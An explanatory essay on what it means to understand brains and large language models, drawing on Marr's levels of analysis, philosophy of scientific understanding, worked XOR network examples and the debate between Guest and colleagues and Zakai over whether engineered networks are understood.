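# How well brains and large language models are understood, and what "understood" means in the debate

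## What it means to understand a brain or a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers, philosophers and the companies that sell these systems disagree about how well anyone understands them. Some say that nobody knows how they work, some that engineers designed them and so understand them completely, and some that they are no more mysterious than brains. People compare them with brains partly because a language model is a network of many simple connected units, an idea computer scientists borrowed loosely from nerve cells. Neuroscientists have also long tried to explain a network of that general kind.

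Much of the disagreement depends on what "understand" means. A person may understand a system in the sense that she built it, or in the sense that she can repair it, and neither guarantees the other. Distinguishing these senses requires some background on what brains and language models consist of.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells, mostly through a tree of short fibres called dendrites. In a typical neuron, when the combined input pushes the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a longer fibre, the axon, towards other cells. The axon meets those cells at tiny junctions called synapses, where the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience.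 Most neuroscientists think these changes are a main basis of learning.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who turned to computer vision in the 1970s, put the ratio of connections to cells in a brain at about ten thousand to one. Marr (1982) wrote in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, because wires are harder to add to a flat chip than to tissue that grows in three dimensions.

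A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from slice to slice. The first animal with a nearly complete map was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. A connectome shows which cells connect to each other but not how they fire. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that the worm's map alone was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

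### Tokens, weights and layers

Current language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains, the program first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an identifying number. A common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted to represent something like the token's possible meanings.

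These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. Keller and Eisenmann's example is the word "bat", whose vector may start out with traces of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. From the vector at every position a head computes three shorter vectors, which engineers call the query (q), the key (k) and the value (v). It compares the query at position i with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one:

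aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. The head's output at position i is the sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, so a large aᵢⱼ means that position i takes much of its new information from position j. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a grid of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second grid. People usually call the intermediate results the model's "neurons". After the last block, the program converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

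A weight is a number, set by training, that determines how strongly one part of a language model's network affects another. Weights stay the same while people use the model. An activation is a number the network computes while processing an input, and it changes with every input. The rough counterparts in a brain are synaptic strength for weights and neural firing for activations.

A language model's weights are learned in training, not written by hand. Training starts from random values and runs through an enormous amount of text. At each position t, the training program checks what probability p the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the total −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where the x's are the tokens. This makes the model give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Keller and Eisenmann call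 it surprising that models with so simple an objective can handle a vast range of tasks.

Developers then tune the model further. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests and suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. "Reasoning" models go through a further stage, in which they learn to produce intermediate tokens before answering.

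### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists were considering what counts as explaining a network long before language models existed, and the framework they use most often is Marr's. He developed it after becoming dissatisfied with his own earlier work. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He later wrote that even if the theory was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He also objected that the celebrated discovery of cells that respond to the sight of a hand did not enable anyone to build a hand detector. In his view, researchers were describing what cells do without analyzing the problem the cells were solving.

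Marr proposed that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. He used a cash register as his example. A chess engine whose programmer wrote every rule it follows is another example.

The computational level covers what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. A chess engine, for example, takes a position and returns a move, with the aim of winning. Marr thought a theory at this level should do more than name the operation. For the cash register, he listed what shoppers expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) and pointed out that these conditions define addition and no other operation. Chess has a theory of this kind. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so every position p has a value V(p) for the side to move under best play. V(p) is the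 largest value of −V(p′) over the positions p′ that the player can reach in one move, and the right move is one that reaches that maximum.

The algorithmic level covers how the engine represents the board and what procedure it uses to choose a move. No computer can work out V for most positions, so the engine needs a substitute. It might store the board as a list of 64 squares and look six half-moves ahead (three by each side). It would then score the resulting positions by adding up the pieces, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight and five for a rook, and choose the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. Another engine could do the same job mostly from a library of stored openings and endings. The two would have different weaknesses. An opponent could beat the first with a threat that takes more than six half-moves to carry out, and the second by playing unusual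 moves that its library doesn't cover.

The implementation level is the physical realization of the algorithm. For a computer program, this is the compiled code and the processor that runs it. The same algorithm can run on very different hardware. Marr's favourite example was a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that played perfect tic-tac-toe.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so some facts call for an explanation at one level in particular. The physical mechanism of the eye explains the afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb, but an account of why a line drawing of a cube flips between two orientations has to mention the two possible cubes. He gave the computational level priority, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. But in the dialogue that closes *Vision* (1982),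 he grants that the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware, and that a brain might use a cruder version of a theory because neurons cannot easily carry out the better one. The scheme also does not depend on having exactly three levels. An earlier memo by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four, and Poggio's *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) updated the scheme thirty years after *Vision*.

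He and colleagues apply the three levels to both brains and transformers, and ask researchers to state which level a finding belongs to. A computational claim might be that a model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim might be that it first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the verb to match. An implementation claim might be that particular units encode singular and plural.

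A trained network raises a difficulty that the hand-written engine does not. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people know a language model's hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications in its software and its training objective, yet keep finding abilities they failed to predict from this knowledge. The matrix multiplications are an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the same sequence would run with any other set of weights, including useless ones, so knowing the sequence is not enough to determine which procedure a particular set of weights carries out. Whether the builders' knowledge already counts as understanding is disputed separately.

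### Six senses of "understand"

Three of the things people mean by "understand" correspond roughly to Marr's levels. People also use the word for three things outside those levels: knowing how a system came about, predicting what it will do, and being able to change it.

| Sense | What the person knows or can do | In the chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | How the system came to be, through its design, training, development or learning rule | How the author designed the program and arrived at its piece values |
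| Structure | What the parts are, how each behaves and how they connect | The compiled code, instruction by instruction, and the chip's circuit diagram |
| Task | What the system does, or what shaped it to do so | It returns legal chess moves, and good ones |
| Algorithm | The steps and internal representations by which it does the task | The board encoding, the look-ahead and the scoring rule |
| Prediction | What the system will do in new conditions, without running it | Its next move in a position nobody has tried on it |
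| Control | How to change or repair it with the intended effect and few others | How to cure its poor rook endings without spoiling its openings |

A spectator who knows the rules of chess understands a chess computer only in the task sense. An electrical engineer with its circuit diagram and a printout of its machine code understands it in the structure sense. She can follow any single step but may never notice that the program is looking ahead. Marr similarly argued that nobody should try to understand the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies, through the transistors of the machine that runs it. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar point. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and a reader would still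 not know where in it to look for turbulence or temperature.

Now suppose the author stops guessing piece values and lets a tuning program adjust them over a million practice games. The program sets the bishop at 3.4 points. She knows exactly how that number arose, so she understands it in the construction sense, but she may have no idea what about her engine's play makes 3.4 work better than 3.1.

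A person can understand a chess engine in the algorithm sense without being able to predict its moves, and the reverse is also possible. The programmer knows the search procedure perfectly, but with about thirty legal moves in each position, looking six half-moves ahead gives 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Engines use shortcuts to skip most of these, but far too many remain for a person to work through, so in a complicated position she has to run the program to find out what it will play. Marr complained that the same was true of many early AI programs, and blamed researchers who had mistaken their programs for theories of the task. Meanwhile, a club player who has lost to the engine two hundred times may know that it takes any undefended pawn, and predict it well in such positions, without having seen any of its code.

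Control is also separate from the other senses of understanding. Anyone can weaken the engine by turning down its depth setting, without knowing how it works. The author knows the algorithm, but may raise the value of a knight to fix one bad habit and find that the engine now gives up rooks too readily. Some scientists give control special weight. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, for example, judged whether a field understands a system by whether it can fix it.

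### Which behaviour, how much of it, and who holds the explanation

Even after settling what "understand" means, people who say they understand a brain or a language model need to specify what about it they understand. Marr's example was the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. He was content to say that it applies a filter that picks out changes in brightness at a particular scale, and he had a formula for that filter. A physiologist would want to know how the retina computes the formula, and a receptor chemist would hardly think the formula concerned the retina at all. Each wants a different fact explained. According to *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena*, a main job of the computational level is to settle which phenomenon a mechanism should account for. Similarly, explaining how a language model adds two-digit numbers may do little to explain how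 it writes a sonnet.

Understanding also varies in amount. Marr described the visual system that steers a housefly as about five fast, rigid control systems. Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen had studied it for 14 years. One control system makes the fly land when the scene in front of it expands quickly enough. Another turns the fly towards a small moving target, using the target's angle and angular speed, and the delay from seeing to turning is 21 milliseconds. Marr reckoned that the known parts made up "probably about 60% of fly vision". Such estimates are rare, and he did not say whether he meant 60 per cent of behaviours, of neurons or of the variation in flight paths. Those could give very different numbers, so a percentage means little unless its author says what it is a percentage of.

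The last qualification is who holds the explanation. It may be in one person's head, it may exist only across a field, or part of it may exist only in a computer. Scientists often divide work, as Humphreys notes, so that no single person understands all of it. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) discusses the proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, which no human could do by hand in a reasonable time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians cannot survey the proof, but Paul Teller, also a philosopher, replied that Appel and Haken did survey it, with a computer as their instrument. The same question of whether people can survey something by using a computer comes up whenever a program produces an explanation too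 long for anyone to read.

### What philosophers of science require

Philosophers have worked on scientific understanding mostly since the 1990s, and one of their first tasks was to distinguish it from the feeling of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits Henk de Regt with the now standard view that the "aha" experience is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Psychological research also gives reason to distrust the feeling, since Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

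*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) starts from the simplest account of understanding, on which to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Strevens imagines a physics student who has learned by rote to draw the arrow for the force with which a slope pushes back on a sliding block. The student knows the right explanation of the block's motion but does not see why that arrow belongs there. Strevens proposes that to grasp an explanation is to be able to recognize instances of the things it mentions.

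Others ask for a broader set of abilities. Alison Hills, as cited in Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning*, requires that a person can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, draw the conclusion from it, and do the same for slightly different cases. De Regt asks that scientists can draw inferences from a theory without exact calculation, which is close to a mild form of the prediction sense. The chess engine's author can do this, because although she cannot name the engine's next move, she can say at once that two more half-moves of look-ahead would stop it falling for a certain trap. Emily Sullivan doubts that such abilities add anything special, arguing that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities. Beisbart condenses these accounts into four conditions that most of their defenders could accept. A person must have an explanation, it must be correct at least in central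 respects, and she must accept it with justification and be able to reason with it.

If grasp is an ability, reading the right papers may not be enough to give a field's members the field's understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can pass on understanding by telling someone something. Myles Burnyeat held that she cannot, although she can pass on knowledge of a train time that way. Stephen Grimm replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that someone who explains a late arrival with the word "traffic" seems to pass on understanding, if the listener already has the background.

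Understanding also comes in degrees. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa gives the example of an atmospheric physicist and her first-year student, who both understand why the sky is blue. The physicist understands it better because she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together. On his account, saying without qualification that someone understands something requires a level of understanding between a bare minimum and an ideal that nobody could improve on, and context sets that level. Khalifa knows about the accelerator pedal, so he understands why his car moves by a driver's standards but not by a mechanic's. *Explicating objectual understanding* also lets context set the threshold, and it measures the degree of understanding by how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well she can justify her commitment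 to it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether anyone understands it, if they set the threshold differently.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that affect whether she can trust and justify the result). The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He had computer simulations in mind, which run through so many steps so quickly that no person or group can check every one.

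By that definition, if each position the hand-written chess engine examines counts as a relevant element, the engine is opaque even to its author, who understands the algorithm but cannot inspect the run. Beisbart questions what counts as "relevant". If a computation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist can know them all, so it is not opaque. Nobody can know every single addition, but it is doubtful that each one matters. He prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. On this reading the chess engine is much less opaque, because its author can usually trace a bad move to the depth limit or the scoring rule. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also treats opacity as a matter of degree.

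Humphreys defines essential opacity in terms of the limits of the human mind. Alvarado (2021) argues instead, in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, that the opacity of some computer simulations and machine-learning systems does not come from any shortcoming of the observer.

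## The view that language models are understood because people built them

Some researchers think that a machine that people designed should not be called opaque. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to applying mysterianism, the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, to an engineered mechanism. They call this "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". In their view, people know the structure of an artificial neural network because they designed and built it. People also know what the network is for and which mathematical function it should approximate, namely the one that maps each input to its target output.

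In June 2026 Alon Zakai, a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation, quoted the preprint at length and replied to it in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks At The Algorithmic Level*. He agrees with the preprint on most of the facts, so it is fairly easy to find where he disagrees.

The preprint also answers obvious objections. Each unit in a network does roughly the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and Guest and colleagues ask why hundreds or thousands of such units should be harder to understand than one. They argue that people can understand a network without being able to predict everything it will do, just as physicists understand a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) though nobody can predict its motion for long. On this view, the part people do not understand is the data inside the model. *Understanding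 Artificial Neural Networks* also attributes what is new about recent networks to the amount of data, which grew from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in 2018 and essentially the whole accessible internet in 2025.

Guest and colleagues give a commercial explanation for why so many people say that nobody understands these systems. They argue that "understanding" has no technical meaning in such statements, and that the people who use the word this way are selling AI by mystifying it. IBM quotes one such statement by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Zakai concedes that a chief executive may say such things to raise the company's valuation. But a motive for making a claim does not make it false, and some companies have the opposite motive. A company that wants to sell a model to hospitals, for example,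 has good reason to say that it understands its product.

### What the builders chose

Whether people understand language models because they built them depends on what "built" covers. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes a recipe that people certainly understand. It consists of the matrices (grids of numbers) that make up the network, the objective, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step. Somebody had to write all of this as code, so somebody knows it.

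Nobody set a language model's weights by hand, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance. Gyges points out that the makers of language models are therefore reverse-engineering their own product, whereas people normally reverse-engineer a machine because its maker won't tell them how it works. People have reliably made other things without knowing how they work. For example, brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did.

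In Marr's terms, Zakai holds that people understand networks at the top level (the goal) and the bottom level (the arithmetic), but not at the algorithmic level between them. He grants that knowing the top and bottom is an important kind of understanding, and that a person can understand a system without knowing or predicting everything about it. He wants the middle level as well for a practical reason, which he illustrates with an app that adds up the carbohydrates and vitamins in a meal for someone with diabetes. The user knows what the app is for and could in principle inspect its machine code. Before trusting it with her health, she would still want to know whether its figures come from a database that experts maintain, and whether it allows for nutrients that block the absorption of others.

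### One unit and many

The argument from one unit to many is precise enough to check. A logistic unit with two inputs multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output p is above ½ exactly when the total inside the brackets is above zero, so an output above ½ can count as "yes" and anything else as "no".

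Consider a hallway light with a switch at each end, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. With 1 for up and 0 for down, a single unit that computes it must meet four conditions:

- Both switches down, light off: b ≤ 0
- Both switches up, light off: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0
- Only the left switch up, light on: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the right switch up, light on: w₂ + b > 0

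Adding the two "off" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the two "on" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no single logistic unit computes XOR, however long anyone trains it. Training a unit on the four cases with the usual objective pushes w₁, w₂ and b towards zero, where the unit outputs ½ for all four.

Three units are enough, with two of them (h₁ and h₂) feeding a third. One way to do it is to count the raised switches:

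h₁ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)
h₂ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)
p = σ(20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10)

Here h₁ is close to 1 when at least one switch is up, h₂ is close to 1 only when both are, and the output is "yes" for at least one but not both. Another network, with the same three units connected in the same way, looks for two particular patterns:

h₁ = σ(20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10)
h₂ = σ(−20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)
p = σ(20h₁ + 20h₂ − 10)

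Now h₁ is close to 1 when only the left switch is up, h₂ when only the right one is, and the output is "yes" if either pattern is present. Rounded to whole numbers, the activations are:

| Switches (left, right) | Counting network: h₁, h₂ | Pattern network: h₁, h₂ | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

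The two networks have the same type of unit, purpose and target function, which is everything Guest and colleagues list as known, but their algorithms differ. Silencing h₂ in the counting network leaves the light on when both switches are up, while silencing it in the pattern network leaves the light off when only the right switch is up. If both switches stick halfway, at ½, the counting network outputs almost exactly 1 and the pattern network almost exactly 0. Someone who knew only the units and the task could not have predicted these results.

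Both networks score perfectly on the task, so a perfect score would not have helped her. *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines this kind of inference, in which researchers reason from a model's performance to claims about the mind and brain. People in the field also debate which algorithm a model carries out.

The inference from one unit to many would be sound if the units only multiplied and added. Two such layers, with weights W₁ and W₂, compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, the output of a single layer. A thousand such layers would therefore do no more than one. The bend in the logistic curve prevents the layers from being equivalent to one. Current language models use other nonlinear functions, with the same effect.

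The XOR example only partly supports Zakai. It shows that knowing a network's units and task isn't enough to know its algorithm, but not that the algorithm is hard to find. Each network has only nine weights and constants, and a patient reader can work out the algorithm from them in a few minutes. A defender of the preprint can also correctly say that a model's developers have all its weights, and that the weights distinguish the two networks. But a developer with billions of weights is no better placed to find the algorithm than the engineer with a printout of the chess program's machine code.

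Guest and colleagues hold, more radically, that bridging the gap between Marr's levels is impossible in principle, in both engineered and biological systems. In a passage that Zakai quotes, they treat the step between levels as a case of a puzzle from the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined walking through a thinking machine as if through a mill and finding parts pushing on one another but never a perception. They may be right about perceptions, but the claim seems too strong for algorithms. The statement "h₁ is on when at least one switch is up" connects a unit's arithmetic to a step in a procedure, and anyone can check it against the table.

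### What networks can compute and what training finds

The preprint also describes networks as "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. Zakai replies with two mathematical results about what networks can do.

One is universal approximation: a large enough network with a hidden layer can match any continuous function (over a bounded range of inputs) as closely as anyone likes. The case of a single input x gives an idea of why. Take two steep logistic units and subtract one from the other:

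σ(k(x − c)) − σ(k(x − d)), with k large and c < d

The result is close to 1 when x lies between c and d and close to 0 elsewhere, forming a bump. Two hundred hidden units make a hundred bumps side by side. If the output unit multiplies each bump by the height of the desired curve at that point and adds them up, the network approximates the curve in a hundred small steps, and more units make the steps finer.

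But the network in this construction is a lookup table that stores one height for each small range of inputs, which is close to how Guest and colleagues picture networks in general. Universal approximation concerns which outputs a network can produce, and by itself it doesn't show whether the network uses an interesting procedure to produce them.

Zakai's other result, Turing completeness, is about procedures. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can. Zakai's careful version is that for any algorithm and problem size, some network is large enough to run that algorithm on problems of that size. A transformer cannot loop while computing a single token, because the vectors pass through its blocks only once. It can therefore only run a version of the algorithm with every repetition laid out in advance. Reasoning models partly escape this limit by producing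 intermediate tokens and taking them back in as input, but they can take in only a limited amount of text. Strict Turing completeness requires unlimited time and memory, which neither these models nor laptops have.

These results refute the claim that networks can *only* provide correlations, if "can" covers any possible setting of the weights. They do not show which settings training finds, and Zakai calls it an open question whether training really searches the space of all algorithms. Small networks often get stuck at weights that no slight adjustment improves, even though better ones exist. Large networks get stuck less often, and nobody has proved whether a network that is large enough always escapes.

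Even in the hallway example, the training rule can lead to more than one algorithm. The error is almost zero near the counting network's weights, so a training run that starts near them will stay near them, and the same is true of the pattern network. The random starting values can affect which one a developer gets.

So whether trained language models do more than correlate is an empirical question. Zakai's best evidence is that networks can play expert chess after training on far more games than they could memorize, while a single logistic regression cannot identify the legal moves. He also gave a language model a scene in which a soldier shouts at someone called Crevyzik to run, and the model summarized it correctly. The name is invented and almost certainly appears in no training text. The model may treat names as a programmer treats variables, applying the same procedure to any name,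 or correlations between sentence patterns may be enough to produce the summary. Zakai leans towards the first explanation but considers the second reasonable. Interpretability researchers have recovered some algorithms from trained networks, which is better evidence than inferring a mechanism from a summary.

### Pendulums

A double pendulum follows equations that fit on a few lines, but at energies where it swings wildly, its motion is chaotic, and a small error in measuring its starting position grows roughly exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends good prediction by only three seconds. Guest and colleagues conclude that failing to predict a system is compatible with understanding it. Zakai agrees about the pendulum. The chess engine in the previous section is another example, since its programmer knows its algorithm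 but still has to run it to find out its move. So the fact that nobody can predict what a language model will write does not by itself show that nobody understands it.

The pendulum is a weaker analogy for what people don't know about networks. Physicists cannot predict a pendulum's motion for long because they cannot measure its position exactly, whereas developers can read every weight and input token exactly. The pendulum's equations also let a physicist draw conclusions without solving them, such as that a pendulum released with too little energy will never flip over. De Regt holds that understanding requires this sort of inference without exact calculation. The formulas for attention and feed-forward layers support very few such inferences about why a model writes one poem and not another.

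Zakai compares a network to a large collection of billiard balls. Physicists knew how individual balls collide long before statistical mechanics explained how large numbers of particles behave together. Few would deny that the later theory added understanding, even though it revealed nothing new about a single collision. Understanding a network might require a similar theory, although the comparison does not guarantee that a neat one exists for any given model.

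On an Italian mailing list, a reader of the preprint made a different objection. He thought neural networks were perfectly comprehensible, since anyone who reruns the formulas gets the same result. But he denied that they resemble pendulums and databases, because hardly anyone can reproduce a giant network. Producing the weights takes an astronomical number of operations, and even a toy language model he had written, with 260,000 of what he called data points, took millions of calculations. This is a fair complaint about who can check a company's work, but it doesn't bear much on whether the company understands the result. A richer laboratory could repeat the training run and know no more about the algorithm than before.

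### Databases and compression

Guest and colleagues explain what remains unknown by comparing networks with databases. They consider a library of paper documents and a digital copy that people can search with a query language. In both cases, they argue, a scholar wants to understand the contents and has little interest in the paper or the query software. Networks, they say, likewise "exclusively house data". The comparison has some appeal, because if a language model gives a strange account of a medieval battle, the reason may well lie in a document that its developers have never read.

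Zakai answers that a network trained on more text than it can hold must compress the text, and that compressing it requires an algorithm. He borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the Web. In the example, a file contains a million worked sums. Standard compression software would shorten the file somewhat, but the best method would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a small calculator program instead. The calculator would reproduce every sum in the file and also correctly answer sums that were not in it, which a list of stored sums cannot do.

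Compression can also be crude. A chess network might reduce each board to its piece count, much as the hand-written engine does when it scores a position. It would then treat any two boards with the same pieces as identical, wherever the pieces stand. The training games do not fix the method of compression, which determines what information the network loses from those games and how it evaluates new boards. Zakai considers a network trained only on games by a player who looks two moves ahead. It might learn to look two moves ahead, or it might memorize the games and blunder in other positions.

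Research on "grokking" supports him. In grokking, which sometimes occurs during training, a network that has long seemed only to memorize its training data suddenly begins to do well on examples outside it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if a compact general solution had replaced a collection of memorized cases. The training data is the same before and after, so somebody who knew all of it would still not know which of the two solutions the network was using.

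AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, also fits the database comparison poorly, but for a different reason. It learned to play chess at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself, with no human games. One could still call its games against itself data, but the network had no outside archive to store. A chess player who studies AlphaZero wants to know how it evaluates a position.

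Zakai concludes that the data view and the algorithm view are equivalent, because whatever one side calls an unknown algorithm the other can call unknown compression. That is slightly too generous to the data view. In an ordinary database, an engineer can separate the records from the search software, and she understands the software because somebody wrote it. A trained network has no such separation. None of the nine numbers in the counting network is a record of a light switch or a separate search program, and together they do both jobs. If the stored data and the procedure are the same weights, then people who understand "everything except the data" don't understand the procedure either.

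### What knowledge of the parts rules out

The builders' knowledge still supports firm conclusions about every transformer of the standard kind, whatever its weights turn out to encode. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and the tokens in the input. The software then picks a token, often with a random draw, which is why the same question can get different answers. Repeating the calculation with the same weights, input and draw gives the same token, apart from occasional differences in how machines round numbers.

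This is enough to reject some mystical claims. A model whose weights stay fixed during use cannot remember a conversation from last week; if it appears to, some software has saved text and put it back into the input. It can detect a user's mood only from what the input contains. Guest and colleagues are right to reject claims that a model has some power beyond its arithmetic, because such claims contradict the part of the system that people know best.

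The people who build language models know the parts but not which computation the arithmetic performs. Gyges compares calling a network "just statistics" to calling a river just water, which is true but gives almost no information about any particular river. Zakai thinks the preprint's definition of understanding is one of several valid ones that scientists use, and that the work of understanding in the algorithmic sense is unfinished.

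## The view that brains are better understood than language models

Some people think that scientists understand the human brain better than they understand language models, even though nobody designed the brain and nobody can record more than a tiny part of its activity at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of AI, take this view in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs. They add that neuroscientists have managed this without being able to record every neuron's firing and without having grown the AI researchers.

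Developers can read every number in a model, while neuroscientists work with electrodes and scanners. If developers still know less about models than neuroscientists know about brains, language models may be unusually hard to understand. However, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), posted under the name So8res, Soares wrote that artificial neuroscience has "significant advantages" over the biological kind and will probably reveal what is going on inside AIs, though he complained that it is slow.

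### Deep Blue and the car differential

Yudkowsky and Soares take their standard of understanding from Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have fully explained what every number inside the program meant, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing it would affect the program's play. They contrast this understanding with that of a biochemist who thinks a certain protein may have something to do with Parkinson's disease. In their view, all the work on interpreting AI has not reached one-thousandth of the level of understanding that the engineers had of Deep Blue, though they say they did not calculate this figure.

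Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a similar test in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He argues that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly, whereas it might take decades of work to find a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" to some prompt.

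Language models do badly on both tests, but so do brains. No neuroscientist can state the whole meaning of one synapse in a person's cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain), or explain in terms of neurons why that person said "apple". Comparison with Deep Blue shows how much less well understood language models are than ordinary software, but it can't show that brains are any better understood than language models.

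Yudkowsky and Soares argue more usefully that an explanation has to be at the right level of abstraction. A car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend while a single shaft drives both. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be true but useless. Yudkowsky and Soares compare weights, activations and gradient descent to the quantum fields, much as Marr thought transistors were too low a level for explaining a Fourier transform. So if neuroscientists are ahead, it should be because they know more about the brain's equivalent of gears. They have worked out some neural circuits in detail, but Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that someone could know all about neural firing and still find a person's decisions baffling.

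### Brain regions and limited rewiring

A better argument for the brain came out of an online debate about the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", a common description of neural networks among people who worry about AI. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn attacked the phrase, arguing that matrix multiplication is by far the easiest to interpret of the known ways to build general intelligence. In a brain, by contrast, neurons fire at irregular times, and merely measuring the strength of a synapse can take a lot of work.

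Nathan Helm-Burger, who had spent years studying the brain, accepted all this about neurons. But he argued in the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that brains are easier to understand at the level of whole regions. His example was the substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain. It has a specific job and sits in much the same place in different people and even in different species.

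He also thought that brains can rewire themselves only locally. If a neuron were the size of a house in San Diego, its axon might run across the United States to one neighbourhood of Manhattan. Learning could move the end of the axon by a couple of buildings, but never to Washington. After a stroke, surviving neurons at the edge of the damage might move theirs by ten buildings. Genes control most of the long-range wiring before birth, which is why everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head.

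Much recent research supports him. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that an area of cortex never takes on a truly new function, even after an injury. They describe an experiment on mice, which have a separate patch of cortex for each whisker. Researchers destroyed one patch with a small stroke. Neurons in the neighbouring patches did not switch to the whisker that had lost its patch. Some had already responded to that whisker before the stroke, and their response grew stronger only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on it.

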